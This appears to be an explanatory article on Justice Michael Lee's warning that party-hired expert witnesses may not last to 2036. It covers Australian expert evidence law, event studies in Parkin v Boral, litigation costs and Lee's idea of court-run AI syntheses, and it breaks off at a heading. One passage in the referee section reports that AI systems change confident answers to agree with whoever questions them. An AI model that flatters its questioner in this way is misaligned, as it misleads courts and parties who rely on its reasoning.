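# Justice Michael Lee's warning that expert witnesses may not survive to 2036

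## What Justice Lee said and what expert witnesses do

An expert witness is someone, such as an engineer, doctor, accountant or economist, whose specialised knowledge allows them to give a court opinions as well as facts. In Australian civil cases, one side usually chooses, instructs and pays the expert, whose first duty is nonetheless to the court. Late in 2026, Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court of Australia asked an audience of lawyers, judges and experts whether the traditional expert witness would last another ten years.

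### The keynote

Lee gave the warning in his keynote address at the Expert Witness Symposium 2026, at the Hilton Sydney. This account of his speech relies on one news report, *‘An endangered species’* (Taylor, 2026), which the trade publication Lawyers Weekly published on 2 November. He may have spoken some days earlier. ExpertsDirect, a company, probably organised the event, since it hosted the previous year's symposium, the second in the series, at the same hotel (ExpertsDirect, *Expert Witness Symposium 2025*).

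According to the story, Lee "questioned whether the traditional expert witness will survive the next decade" and asked whether the system needs more than incremental reform. The headline has the words "bold 2036 prediction", but asking these questions doesn't commit him to an answer. The phrase "an endangered species" is in quotation marks in the headline, so it is presumably his. An endangered species can still be saved, so the phrase is a warning rather than a prediction. Taylor describes a speech that blended judicial experience and humour with a vision of 2036, which could be a forecast or a way to get people to think.

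The word "traditional" also limits the scope of Lee's warning. Courts could stop relying on experts hired by each side and still need human specialists in some other role, so Taylor's report does not show that Lee predicted the end of human expertise in court.

Lee gave two reasons for doubting that current practice can continue, the first of which is cost. By Taylor's account, he argued that the rising cost of civil litigation is putting justice out of reach, especially for ordinary individuals and small businesses, and that expert evidence accounts for a significant part of the expense. Procedural steps lead to ever more spending, so courts have to ask whether the usual ways of getting expert help are worth the money. Lee said civil justice is "a system which is failing" to the extent that the cost of going to court forces middle-class people to give up sound claims over things that matter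 to them.

The second reason is AI, which in Taylor's paraphrase is transforming the analysis of specialised knowledge. Litigants pay for experts because judges lack certain kinds of knowledge. If software can supply some of that knowledge cheaply, litigants have less reason to pay experts. The dispute is over how much less, which depends on what experts contribute besides knowledge.

Lee also told the symposium that the problems with expert evidence have been apparent for decades. Courts have introduced procedures to make experts more independent and to narrow their disagreements, and he questioned why the problems so often come to light only after the parties have paid for expensive reports. The complaint goes back at least to 1901, when the American judge Learned Hand, cited in *Managerial Justice and Expert Evidence*, accepted that there were historical reasons for the expert witness's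 survival but still found the practice "fertile of inconvenience".

Lee had also used the sentence about the middle-class litigant before, word for word, in the Sir Harry Gibbs Memorial Oration on 22 August 2026. The Federal Court has published that lecture on AI and the common law in full as Lee (2026), *All the Right Notes*. In it, he also attacked the duelling experts of shareholder litigation and outlined a court-run AI system that might do some of their work. The shared sentence makes some overlap with his symposium keynote likely, but the detailed argument comes from the August speech and should not be quoted as part of the keynote.

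Lee's career gives his complaint some weight. According to his official Federal Court of Australia biography, *The Hon Michael Bryan Joshua LEE*, he started as a solicitor in 1989, became his firm's youngest partner at 29, and moved to the New South Wales Bar in 2002. He took silk, the senior rank of barrister, in 2011 and joined the Federal Court in March 2017. As a barrister he led in some of the country's largest commercial actions and specialised in class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many. Large commercial cases use a lot of expert evidence, so he has seen the process both as a barrister whose side commissioned reports and as a judge who has to read them.

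Lee's interest in AI seems to extend beyond speeches to his cases. In September 2026, Neilson (2026) reported in *Judge puts AI ‘lodestar’ to test in complex class action* that a Federal Court judge, apparently Lee, judging by the accompanying photograph, had encouraged the parties in a class action against McDonald's to use AI to sift an "enormous body" of material. Using AI for document review is much less contentious than using it for expert opinion.

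### Why courts let experts give opinions

Most witnesses may tell a court only what they saw, heard or did. Preston explains why in *Specialised Court Procedures for Expert Evidence*. An opinion is an inference from facts, and drawing inferences is the court's job. Keeping witnesses to the facts gives the court the most reliable basis for its inferences. For example, a bystander can testify that the car crossed the white line, and the judge can then decide whether the driver was careless.

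This works as long as the inference lies within a judge's ordinary knowledge. Preston's counterexample is identifying a threatened species. A lay witness might describe a plant in perfect detail, and the judge would still not know whether it belonged to a protected species. Someone who knows plants has to draw that conclusion from the facts, and in doing so gives an opinion.

Section 76 of Australia's Evidence Act 1995 (Cth), a Commonwealth (federal) law, is the opinion rule. It prevents a party from using evidence of an opinion to prove the fact that the opinion is about (Tiernan, 2012, *The Pre–Conditions to Admissibility Under Section 79 of the Evidence Act*). Section 79(1) makes an exception for a person who has specialised knowledge based on training, study or experience, as long as the opinion is wholly or substantially based on that knowledge.

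So the witness must have specialised knowledge, and the opinion must be based on it. The second condition rules out more experts than one might think. A heart surgeon has specialised knowledge, but the surgeon's opinion on whether a hospital's accounts are honest would not be based on it.

The first condition, specialised knowledge, is broader than it sounds. *Expert evidence*, the Judicial Commission of NSW's guide for judges, quotes *Honeysett v The Queen* (2014), in which the High Court, Australia's highest, defined it as whatever lies outside the knowledge of people who have not trained in, studied or had experience of the subject. It need not be scientific or technical, and a person can have it without a formal qualification.

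Section 79 is one of several exceptions. The Act's table of contents also lists exceptions for lay opinions and for opinions about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander traditional laws and customs (Federal Register of Legislation, 2018). It also shows that section 80 abolished two older restrictions, including the "ultimate issue" rule. The Australian Law Reform Commission, which advises the government on changing the law, describes that rule as a safeguard against experts taking the court's place by answering the question it must decide. The Commission also describes a "basis rule", under which a court admits an expert's opinion only if someone proves the facts it rests on, and adds that courts have applied such rules with varying rigour.

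Experts who are permitted to give opinions also owe a duty to the court, which the Federal Court of Australia restated in 2026 in its practice note on generative AI. A practice note is a court's published instructions on how to run cases before it. Under this one, *GPN AI*, an expert has "an overriding duty to assist the Court impartially", and the report should contain the expert's own opinion and process of reasoning. This duty comes before anything the expert owes to the client. The judge does not have to defer to the expert, and the Federal Court's *Expert Evidence & Expert Witnesses* states that the court "will reach its own conclusion".

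The law requires expert witnesses to give impartial help, but the people who choose and pay them badly want to win. In *Using the 'hot tub'*, Rares, a Federal Court judge, describes the traditional result, in which each party calls one or more experts whose evidence supports its case. This need not involve dishonesty. If a solicitor consults several engineers and hires the one with the most helpful view, neither the solicitor nor that engineer has done anything wrong.

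### One expert's path through a case

Suppose the owners of a model of car sue its maker in the Federal Court, claiming that the gearbox wears out far too early. Their solicitors want a mechanical engineer.

Before any expert report is written, the court expects the parties to tell it how many experts they have in mind, which issues each will address and how best to manage the evidence. The solicitors must also give the engineer the Federal Court of Australia's *Expert Evidence Practice Note (GPN-EXPT)* (2016), and the engineer must agree to be bound by the code of conduct attached to it. The Council of Chief Justices of Australia and New Zealand's *Expert Witnesses* cites rule 23.12 of the Federal Court Rules, which requires a party to give an expert any practice note on expert evidence before retaining them. Downes, in *Briefing an expert in the Federal Court*, a guide for practitioners,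 ranks the 2016 note as the most important material for a lawyer to know before briefing an expert.

The lawyers then send the engineer a brief, which is a letter with a bundle of documents that sets out the questions to answer. The same honest engineer may write quite different reports if asked "Is the gearbox defective?" or "Could this design cause the wear shown in the photographs?" For that reason, the rules require an expert's report to identify the questions that the lawyers put. Mondaq's *Strickland on behalf of the Maduwongga Claim Group* summarises a 2023 case over a claim by the Maduwongga people, in which one expert's supplementary reports failed to do so. The court found that the lack of transparency about how her reports were produced undermined its confidence in them. It also doubted her for other reasons, including that she had "slipped into advocacy" against the opposing expert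 and had twice misquoted an important passage.

The brief also contains the factual assumptions, which are facts the engineer did not witness but is to take as true. The solicitors may ask the engineer to assume that the owners serviced their cars on schedule and that the temperature logs are accurate. The engineer's opinion is then that the gearbox was defective if those assumptions are true. If the evidence at trial shows that half the owners skipped their services, the conclusion could be useless even though the engineer reasoned correctly from the assumptions.

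A report that omits its assumptions fares even worse. In a 2026 ruling, the Federal Court of Australia considered one that left out significant assumptions and did not explain how the expert's field of knowledge, applied to the facts, produced the opinion. The judge ruled against the report and said it would have carried no weight anyway. The judge then adjourned the case so that a barrister could be found to help prepare the expert report free of charge. This bears on Lee's point about cost, because it suggests that an expert needs a lawyer's help to write a report that a court will accept.

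The engineer then writes a draft, usually discusses it in conferences with the solicitors and barristers, and writes further drafts. Lawyers have a proper role in this because they know what a court needs to see, but they can easily go from making an opinion clearer to making it more helpful to their client. *Instructing Experts* (2018), by FTI Consulting, a firm that works in the field, highlights the terms "hired gun", "inappropriate communications" and "contamination" in the 2016 practice note, which give a fair idea of the court's concerns. Since 2026, the engineer has also had to disclose certain uses of generative AI.

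The finished report goes to the other side. The carmaker's engineer has by now written a report based on different assumptions or will write one in reply. The owners' engineer may answer that reply. If either engineer changes their mind, the code provides for a supplementary report. Each report requires its own round of instructions, meetings and drafts, and each side pays for its own reports.

After that the court may send the two engineers into a conclave, a meeting without the lawyers, where they work out what they agree and disagree on and set out the result in a joint report. The court sometimes helps to run these meetings. The Federal Court of Australia's *Tips and traps in expert witness conferences and joint reports*, a notice for a 2026 seminar on patent cases, lists two of the court's registrars, who are senior court officials, as facilitators. A conclave can narrow a dispute a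 great deal. Two engineers who have filed hundreds of pages against each other may find that they differ only over the temperature logs. But in this sequence the experts meet to find the real disagreement only after each side has paid for at least one full report, which is what Lee complained of at the symposium.

The order is not fixed, and Lee has varied it himself. When Bruce Lehrmann, a former political staffer, sued the television broadcaster Network Ten for defamation, Network Ten served a lip-reader's report on security footage only four days before the hearing. Mondaq's *Lehrmann v Network Ten Pty Limited (Expert Evidence) [2023] FCA 1577* records that Lee let Network Ten rely on the report, put off deciding whether it was admissible, and in the same order directed a conclave with any lip-reader Lehrmann might find, to produce a joint report. Later, Lee and the barristers for all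 parties entered the witness box and stood behind the lip-reader, who had prepared his transcript from magnified footage. Mondaq's *Lehrmann v Network Ten Pty Limited Trial Judgment 2024 FCA 369* describes this as possibly a first for an Australian court.

At trial, the opposing barrister cross-examines the engineer to try to show that the opinion is wrong, overstated or based on assumptions that no longer hold. The alternative is concurrent evidence, or a "hot tub", in which opposing experts give evidence together and question each other. According to the account that introduces Rares, Australian courts have more experience with it than any others. Under either method, the judge must then evaluate the engineers' evidence and, if they still disagree, may have to choose between them on a subject the judge needed them to explain.

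Two other arrangements avoid a contest between opposing experts. In the first, both sides instruct a single joint expert instead of one each. FTI Consulting points out that, under the 2016 practice note, parties are already expected to consider whether a common expert would be appropriate. In the second, the court sends a question to a referee, a specialist who investigates it and writes a report that the court may adopt, vary or reject. Section 54A of the Federal Court of Australia Act 1976 allows the court to appoint referees. Lee was interested in them long before he talked about AI. The Federal Court of Australia's *Justice Lee* lists a June 2019 paper on case management and insolvency in which he urged insolvency practitioners to be more open and creative about using referees.

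## Justice Lee's case against party-hired experts

Lee set out his complaint about expert evidence most fully in the Sir Harry Gibbs Oration of August 2026. His main charge is that the parties pay for an elaborate process that too often leaves the judge with two opposite opinions and a factual dispute neither expert can settle. Bias is a lesser part of his complaint, and he does not accuse experts of incompetence.

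### The argument in the oration

Lee told his audience that expert reports "commonly extend to hundreds of pages". Each procedural innovation looked sensible on its own, and each advance in technology gave the parties more material, but he considers the cumulative result "increasingly unmanageable".

A lot of the work goes beyond writing the report, and Lee lists much the same steps as in the gearbox case, from the brief to cross-examination. Each step is hard to object to, but together they can cost an unreasonable amount. If the owners' engineer has misread a temperature log, the solicitors ought to send a correction, and if the carmaker's engineer has found a flaw, the owners' engineer ought to answer it.

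Neither side can safely be the first to stop hiring experts, either, though both might be better off without them. In *Parkin v Boral Limited (Materiality Evidence Ruling)*, where he ruled on an objection to an accounting academic's evidence, Lee (2025) described how the spending escalates in shareholder class actions. The shareholders have to prove that the information a company kept back was material, which roughly means that it would have influenced people who commonly buy and sell shares. This may be obvious, but the shareholders are nervous about relying on that, so they hire what Lee calls "a member of the intelligentsia". The company doesn't want to leave that evidence unanswered, so it hires its own expert. If the case settles, the clients have paid for evidence that no judge will use. If it doesn't, the judge has to work through material that is often little or no help.

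The experts that parties pay for commonly contradict each other. Lee said in the oration that in shareholder cases, the applicant's expert usually finds that the company's news had a significant effect on the share price, and the respondent's expert finds that it did not. He compared their reports to the rival medical reports that injured plaintiffs and insurers used to put before the District Court. He also said that partisan bias remains a real problem despite efforts to deal with it.

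His most interesting claim is that the dispute, "more often than not", comes back to the factual assumptions. If he is right, the parties in the gearbox case may have paid for several hundred pages of engineering evidence when they really disagree about whether the owners serviced their cars. A mechanical engineer has no special ability to answer that. The judge could have heard from the owners and looked at the service records before anyone briefed an engineer.

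Lee cites *Dasreef v Hawchar* here, a 2011 High Court decision about a stonemason with silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing silica dust. The trial judge had used an expert's estimate of how much dust the man had breathed. The High Court held that an expert must show how specialised knowledge, applied to assumed or observed facts, produced the opinion, and that this estimate failed the test. *Dasreef* therefore explains why an opinion is only as good as its link to the assumptions behind it. But it sets a rule about what evidence a court may admit and doesn't measure how often expert disputes turn out to be disputes about facts. Lee relies on his own experience and that of other judges and barristers for that.

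Justice Lee still accepts that in many cases only a suitably qualified human can sensibly supply the specialised knowledge. His own case *McNickle v Huntsman* shows why. He had to decide whether a product caused cancer, a scientific question he would have had to answer whatever facts he first found about the parties. He urged the parties to have that question tried first. The applicant resisted, then lost on the point, and the early answer saved a great deal of money.

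### How an event study works

Lee's example was event studies, which economists use to estimate how much a particular piece of news moved a share price.

Suppose a company hides bad news for six months. People who bought its shares in that time paid too much, and they want the difference back. Nobody can look up what the share price would have been if the company had disclosed the news. An economist has to infer it from how the price moved when the news came out, after allowing for anything else that affected the price that day.

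The economist first picks an event window, say the day of the announcement, and an estimation window, say the 120 trading days before it. The economist then fits a straight line relating the share's daily return to the return on a market index over the estimation window. The line's intercept, alpha (α), is the share's expected return on a day when the market doesn't move. Its slope, beta (β), is how many per cent the share tends to move when the market moves by one per cent. The residual standard deviation is the standard deviation of the actual returns around the line, and it measures how much the share moves for reasons unrelated to the market.

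The line then gives a prediction for the day of the announcement. The abnormal return is what the prediction leaves unexplained:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

In an invented example, alpha is 0 and beta is 1.2. On the day of the announcement, the market falls 1% and the share falls 8%. The model predicts a fall of 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −8% − (−1.2%) = −6.8%.

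To test whether ordinary price fluctuations could explain a drop that size, the economist divides the abnormal return by the residual standard deviation (strictly, with a small correction because alpha and beta are themselves estimates). If the residual standard deviation is 2%, the test statistic is −6.8 ÷ 2 = −3.4. Economists conventionally call a result significant at the 5% level when the statistic is above about 1.96 or below about −1.96, so this drop is clearly significant. If the model is right and the residuals follow a normal distribution, chance alone would produce a move this large on fewer than one day in a thousand.

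The company's economist does the same calculation for the same day's fall, but with an estimation window that includes some months of market turmoil. The share price was more volatile then, so the residual standard deviation is 4%. The test statistic is −6.8 ÷ 4 = −1.7, which is not significant. Both economists have done the arithmetic correctly.

The choice of index matters too. Suppose an industry index fell 4% that day. With a beta of 1.2 against that index, the model predicts a fall of 4.8%, so most of the drop is no longer abnormal.

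| Expert's choices (invented figures) | Predicted return | Abnormal return | Residual standard deviation | Test statistic | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm estimation window, market index | −1.2% | −6.8% | 2% | −3.4 | Yes |
| Turbulent estimation window, market index | −1.2% | −6.8% | 4% | −1.7 | No |
| Calm estimation window, industry index | −4.8% | −3.2% | 2% | −1.6 | No |

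An economist who tests only for a fall could get a significant result even from the turbulent window, because the cut-off is then about −1.64. "Not significant" is also easy to misuse in a courtroom. In the second row, the best estimate of the effect is still −6.8%. The economist has failed to rule out chance, but hasn't shown that the news had no effect.

The calculation gets harder if, on the same day as it admits the hidden problem, the company also cuts its profit forecast for unrelated reasons. The −6.8% now reflects both pieces of news, and the formula cannot divide it between them. One expert might attribute 5 percentage points to the hidden problem and 1.8 to the forecast, and the other might do the reverse. If the shares stood at $10 and the people suing had bought 50 million of them, the first split makes the claim worth roughly $25 million and the second roughly $9 million. The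 experts will have to argue for their splits from analysts' comments, comparable companies and general experience, and this is where a party-hired expert has the most room to help the client.

Economists have known about these weaknesses for a long time. Lee (2026) reviewed some of the academic literature in *Parkin v Boral Limited (Initial Trial Judgment No 1)*, the judgment that prompted his remarks in the oration. He took from MacKinlay's 1997 survey the point that nobody observes a "normal" return, so the answer always depends on a model. Kothari and Warner describe a "joint-test problem", in which every event study tests both whether the news moved the price and whether the model of normal returns is right, so a striking result could mean that the model is wrong. Fisch, Gelbach and Klick add that an event study can show only that a price change was highly unusual, not that the market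 reacted rationally, and that it has limited power to separate pieces of news that came out together.

Lee himself adds that experts may choose their windows, models and control variables after the event, when they already know what the share price did. He still thinks the technique can be useful, but that judges should treat it as a basis for inference and not take coefficients and confidence intervals as proof of precise measurement.

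### What Lee decided in *Parkin v Boral*

Boral is an Australian building materials company. Finance staff in its North American windows business had been manipulating the accounts, and Boral told the market on 5 December 2019 that it had found "certain financial irregularities". It later said the accounts had overstated pre-tax earnings by US$24.4 million between March 2018 and October 2019. Shareholders sued, and the trial took 17 hearing days between August 2024 and March 2026. Lee's judgment of 13 August 2026 has 899 paragraphs.

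The shareholders won on a much narrower case than the one they had brought. Lee held that Boral should have disclosed the substance of the problem by 26 August 2019, and that it had also misled the market about its results. Despite what his oration might suggest, he did not reject the event studies. Boral argued that the evidence of the shareholders' expert, Dr Voetmann, was full of errors and deserved no weight, but Lee expressly declined to decide whether that was so. He wanted more help from both sides on whether the faults were peculiar to this study or common to all event studies. His remarks about the method are general observations, and he did not decide whether either expert was right.

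He could leave the question open because he didn't need the studies to decide whether Boral had broken the law. To assess materiality, the judge asks what a reasonable person would have expected on 26 August 2019, before anyone knew how the market would react. An event study measures how it reacted afterwards. Lee found that "ordinary commercial commonsense" was enough to decide materiality, because investors would obviously care that somebody had been inflating a division's profits for about 18 months. He used the later fall in the share price only as an imperfect cross-check.

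This is close to what Lee had predicted. In the evidence ruling of February 2025, he said he suspected that materiality would come down to "robust common sense", as it had in almost every such case he had seen in 25 years. He admitted the accounting academic's evidence anyway. He thought all of Boral's objections had some merit and doubted that the evidence would prove much, but the case already contained so much material that excluding this report would have saved little. A judge who thinks expert evidence excessive can still end up admitting it, because the parties have already paid for it by the time of the objection.

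The Boral judgment complicates the picture of experts who reliably contradict each other, because the two sides' experts, Dr Voetmann and Dr Unni, agreed on the most purely statistical part of the exercise. Boral's shares fell from $4.92 to $4.61, about 6%, on the day after the announcement. Nobody disputed that this reaction was statistically significant, and both experts put the abnormal return at about −6.8%, the same figure as in the invented example above. The actual fall was slightly smaller, so their models must have predicted a small rise that day.

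The parties disagreed about what the −6.8% meant. The December 2019 news differed from what Boral had kept back in August because it included a more precise estimate of the damage, word of a continuing investigation, and information about management and controls. Boral also argued that investors were reacting to earlier disappointments and to the fear of worse to come. The shareholders needed to show that releasing the less detailed news in August would have lowered the share price by a similar amount. To test that, a court has to decide what Boral would have said in August and what investors already knew, which are largely questions of fact.

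*Boral* is fairly good evidence for Lee's claim that disputes return to the assumptions, but it only weakly supports his claim that experts reach opposite results. Even after a judge had decided exactly what Boral should have announced on 26 August, someone would still have to estimate how that announcement would have affected the share price. Using common sense, a judge could much more easily conclude that the price would have fallen than that it would have fallen by 4%.

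Lee put off the question of loss because the High Court was about to consider a similar problem in a case against the Commonwealth Bank. The High Court's listing of the appeal, *Zonia Holdings Pty Ltd v. Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, describes a share price drop that followed disclosure of the bank's conduct "together with other regulatory action", which is an example of the second-announcement problem. An appeal bench of the Federal Court had held that the shareholders couldn't simply treat the whole abnormal return as the effect of what the bank had failed to disclose. The shareholders replied that where a wrongdoer has created the uncertainty, the court should make the best estimate it can. Lee saw some force in the underlying point that the longer a company keeps quiet, the more likely the truth is to come out alongside other news, so the conduct that caused the loss may also make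 it harder to measure.

Australasian Lawyer's *High Court rules for Commonwealth Bank in shareholders' continuous disclosure class actions* (2026) reports that the court decided for the bank on 2 December because the information the shareholders said it should have published was incomplete and misleading. The judges therefore did not need to rule on causation and loss. Lee will have to deal with the event studies in *Boral* without the guidance he was waiting for, unless the parties settle at the mediation he proposed. The ruling on completeness may also give Boral a new argument on liability.

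### Whether opposing experts cancel out

Lawyers in this field will recognise the contradictory event studies Lee describes, but there is more than one possible explanation for them. Experts may lean towards whoever pays them. Or two honest economists may start from different defensible models, which is Lee's own explanation for at least part of the pattern. There is also a selection effect, because solicitors need not call an economist whose answer is unhelpful, and parties whose experts broadly agree have more reason to settle. The opinions a judge hears could therefore be sharply opposed even if most economists, asked at random, would give an answer somewhere in the middle. Experiments can separate these explanations better than a judge's recollections can.

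If the experts' studies contradict each other and the judge can't choose between them, the company wins, because the shareholders have the burden of proof. The law firm CBP (2026) lists six earlier shareholder cases that failed on causation and the amount of loss, including those against Myer, Worley and the Commonwealth Bank. CBP says that in each case the court found the shareholders' expert evidence too imprecise.

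That record arguably supports Lee, since the shareholders spent heavily on evidence that didn't prove what they needed it to. But it also makes the nervousness he complains about look rational. He is surely right that investors don't need a professor to tell them that faked profits matter. Proving the amount of the loss is different, and a solicitor who has seen six claims fail for lack of precise expert evidence won't cut spending on experts in the seventh. Boral argued that shareholders generally need a reliable event study to prove any loss at all. Lee was sceptical but hasn't yet ruled on the point.

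Judges do sometimes reach an answer. In April 2026 Justice Murphy found for shareholders of the logistics company Brambles, which according to the law firm Ashurst was the first time an Australian shareholder class action had won at trial on both liability and loss. He accepted market-based causation, the theory that investors can lose money by paying an inflated market price even if they never read anything the company published. The result may not last, because an appeal is pending. On 1 December, Neskovcin (2026), in *Southernwood v Brambles Limited (No 6)*, dealt with what should happen to the shareholders' claims in the meantime. Still, one win after a string of losses suggests that courts can use evidence of this kind, though it has taken them a long time and cost others a lot of money.

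### What expert evidence costs

Lee's argument rests on cost, the point for which he offers the least evidence. He calls the costs "enormous" in the oration and "spiralling" in the Boral evidence ruling. In a third shareholder case, *R&B Investments Pty Ltd (Trustee) v Blue Sky Alternative Investments Limited*, Lee (2025) wrote of "huge sums" spent on opinions "no more insightful than applied common sense". Taylor reports the keynote in similar terms. Lee's long experience deserves respect, but these descriptions don't show whether expert evidence accounts for 5% of the cost of a case or 40%.

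The oration cites one empirical study of Australian litigation, *Delays & Efficiency in Civil Litigation*, but it dates from 1985 and Lee uses it for figures on delay. It found that an average personal injury case could take about four years to end, even though the great majority of cases used no hearing time. If most cases still end without a hearing, many of the parties who commission expert reports early are paying to prepare for a trial that will never happen. The study's figure is a weak basis for estimating how many, because it is forty years old and comes from a different kind of case.

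It is also unclear how much of the money goes to experts. Lee says the costs extend well beyond their fees, although he calls those substantial and, for some overseas experts, extraordinary. Most of the items on his list are work for solicitors and barristers: formulating assumptions, preparing briefs, holding conferences, sending further instructions and cross-examining. Separating the two would require itemised bills, and even these might not be enough, because a barrister who spends a day reading an expert's report is also preparing the rest of the case. The split matters to anyone who hopes to save money with AI, because replacing the expert saves only the expert's fee if the lawyers go on arguing about assumptions, drafts and replies as before.

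Document production is expensive too. In the *R&B Investments* case, even a narrowed set of search terms returned 269,165 documents for one company's receiver to produce. If a single lawyer read fifty an hour, reading them all would take about 5,400 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Lee doubted that the shareholders needed all of the documents.

The same judgment has his best explanation of why event studies cost so much. The parties usually commission them before the court has decided what, if anything, the company did wrong, so the economist has to prepare for every combination of breaches the judge might find. If the shareholders allege five separate failures to disclose, there are 31 possible combinations, and if each could have begun on any of four dates, there are at least 124 cases to cover. The company's economist then must answer them all. Most of this work is useless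 as soon as the judge makes a finding, and Lee notes that some applicants have proved a breach and still lost because their expert hadn't anticipated the precise one. He suggested deciding first whether there was a breach and leaving the loss for later, which would cut the waste without any new technology.

The cases Lee draws on also don't match the middle-class litigants he worries about. Shareholder class actions are large commercial cases, often paid for by a litigation funder, and cheaper event studies would not directly help a family suing a builder over cracked walls. Lee answers that all these litigants are waiting for the same judges. Every unnecessary day a court spends on what he calls "mega-litigation" is a day it can't give to somebody else, perhaps a shopkeeper whose business depends on a quick decision. That is a fair point about court time, but it doesn't address whether the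 family could afford its own building expert.

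## Justice Lee's proposal for court-run AI

Lee's remedy takes up only a few sentences of the August oration. He introduced it tentatively, saying "one can at least imagine a different model in some cases", and accepted that there would be difficulties to work through. It was the first of three uses of AI he suggested. The others were a tool to help people without lawyers set out their cases, and a system that would build a chronology from the documents in a large case. He described those two in more detail, and some of that detail probably applies to expert evidence as well.

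### How the model would work

Lee's proposal is for cases where the real dispute is about the factual assumptions. The judge would decide those facts first or, failing that, fix a limited range of permitted assumptions. The court would then use an AI system to produce an AI synthesis, a summary of the relevant specialised knowledge with links to its sources. The parties could check the sources, point out errors and object to the material the system had used. They could still call expert witnesses where "a genuine controversy remained", and the judge would decide the case.

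Lee suggested that a court provide the tool for people without lawyers by buying access to existing commercial models through a secure portal it controls. The court wouldn't have to write any software. It would specify which material the model could use and for which tasks, and it would require human supervision and outputs that people can trace to their sources.

Suppose the house of the family suing a builder over cracked walls stands on clay. The family says the footings, the concrete base under the walls, are too shallow. The builder blames a row of gum trees that the family planted, because roots draw water out of clay and clay shrinks as it dries. A state court or tribunal would normally hear a case like this, but the steps would be the same.

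Today each side would hire an engineer. The family's solicitors would tell theirs to assume that the family planted the trees a year before the first crack appeared, and the builder's solicitors would tell theirs to assume six years. The first engineer would blame the footings, because trees that young could hardly have dried out much soil, and the second would blame the trees. Each would write a report and a reply, and they would then meet in a conclave, where they would find that they would agree if they knew when the family planted the trees.

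Under Lee's model, the judge would settle that at the start by hearing from the family and looking at the nursery's invoice. Say the answer is two years. The court would then ask the AI system what depth of footing the building standard required on that clay, and how quickly trees of that species dry out the ground around them. The builder might object that one of the studies in the synthesis concerned a different type of clay. Once the synthesis was corrected, engineers would give evidence only if the two sides still disagreed about how much of the damage the trees caused, and only on that question.

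| Stage | With party-hired experts | Under Lee's model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Solicitors choose each engineer's assumptions, and the judge decides the facts at the end | The judge decides the facts first, or fixes a range |
| Specialised knowledge | Each engineer writes a report and a reply | The court obtains one AI synthesis |
| Testing | The engineers hold a conclave, write a joint report and face cross-examination | The parties check the sources and object, and the judge rules on the objections |
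| Remaining disputes | The judge chooses between the engineers | Engineers give evidence on those points only |

The proposal removes the first round of reports and replies, and often the conclave, but it adds an early hearing on the facts, checking, and rulings on objections. The parties will also argue about which sources the system may use and what to ask it, because the wording of the questions matters as much as it does in an engineer's brief.

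Deciding the facts first works much better for ordinary facts, like a planting date, than for facts that take expertise to find. Someone has to dig beside the wall to measure the footings and send soil to a laboratory, which a court's AI portal can't do. Someone also has to know which facts matter. If no engineer has told the family's solicitor that the species of tree makes a difference, the solicitor won't offer evidence about it and the judge won't make a finding. Both sides may therefore need an engineer before the hearing, even though the hearing is meant to make engineers unnecessary.

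AI has a clearer advantage when the judge can't decide the facts early and has to set a range of possibilities instead. Three possible planting dates and two possible depths make six combinations. An engineer would charge for working through all six, but an AI system could do so for little more than the price of one. Shareholder cases could also benefit, because economists often start work on them before anyone knows which breaches the judge will find. People would still have to check all the answers.

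### The comparison with referees

Lee cited referees to show that courts can get specialist help "without surrendering the judicial function". A judge can already refer a question to an engineer under section 54A of the Federal Court of Australia Act and remain free to reject the report. Lee therefore sees no reason why the court must always assemble specialised knowledge as it does now, as long as it stays responsible for the judgment.

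The referee analogy is a decent answer to the worry that judges would be handing over their power, but a weaker reason to trust what the AI system produces. The court picks a named person as referee for a particular question. The parties know the referee's qualifications and can object to, say, an engineer who used to work for the builder. The referee can visit the house and ask for a missing document. The judge can ask the referee what a paragraph of the report means, and a referee who gives a different answer a week later has to explain the change.

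In the oration, for example, Lee discussed document searches in a case between Credit Suisse funds and Insurance Australia. He cited the paragraph number in a July 2026 report by a referee, Edward Cowpe, so anyone who thinks Cowpe was wrong knows whom to ask and about which paragraph.

An AI system will also give reasons if asked, but the reasons it gives afterwards may not describe how it reached its answer. *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026) lists a related reservation held by Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, that AI systems give confident answers and then calmly change or withdraw them when challenged. A barrister who talks an engineer out of an opinion has probably found a weakness in it, but a chatbot may change its answer only because it tends to agree with the person questioning it.

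Lee seems to prefer a human referee for now. Five days after the oration, he had to consider opinion evidence in the Blue Sky shareholder case, where the applicants had filed about 1,400 pages to set out what they proposed to prove. He leaned towards sending the specialist questions to one or more referees, which he thought could be "substantially more cost-effective" than the usual exchange of reports. He reserved AI for the documents and did not suggest an AI synthesis for the specialist questions. He had not reached a final view, and he described the two ideas as parts of the same approach, so this was hardly a retreat from his proposal.

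A court could combine the two by letting a referee use AI to survey the literature and then sign the report. This would save less money, but the referee would still be accountable for the result.

### Information and judgment

Lee builds the oration on a distinction between processing information and exercising judgment. He would give machines the processing, such as collecting and summarising documents, and keep judgment for people. Judgment means knowing which facts matter, weighing competing considerations, and deciding what to do when the information doesn't settle the question. He illustrates the distinction with a television sketch in which the comedian Eric Morecambe mangles Grieg's piano concerto and insists that he is playing all the right notes, but not necessarily in the right order. Lee compares information to the notes and judgment to what makes them music.

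An expert's opinion is partly information and partly something very like what Lee means by judgment. Anyone can look up whether clay shrinks as it dries, but not whether the footings caused most of the cracking in a particular house. To answer that, an engineer has to decide which of the known facts about clay matter and how much weight to give a hairline crack on the far side of the building. Lee concedes something similar about event studies, where he says the treatment of other news may depend on "contestable judgments" about what the market had learned.

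Another part of his argument suggests the opposite. He borrows Aristotle's distinction between scientific knowledge, technical skill and practical wisdom, and says some decisions about what ought to be done "admit of no mechanical answer". His reasons for keeping judgment human concern values, such as whether someone was dishonest or whether a response was proportionate. The cause of a crack in a wall isn't a question about values. On this reading, an engineer's opinion about the cause is a matter of knowledge and skill, and Lee has no objection in principle to getting it from a machine that is good enough. An opinion on whether the builder took reasonable care would be different, because that is a question about values.

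Lee's proposal partly avoids the problem, because the AI system would only "assemble and synthesise" knowledge. If no engineer gives evidence, the judge then has to apply that knowledge to the house. This is sometimes easy, as when the standard requires footings 600 millimetres deep and these are 400. But some questions are more like identifying Preston's threatened plant, where even a perfect description doesn't give the judge the answer. For those questions, the court needs an opinion, and if the AI system gives it, the system is doing more than synthesising knowledge and has taken over the expert's job.

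### The disagreement with Vos

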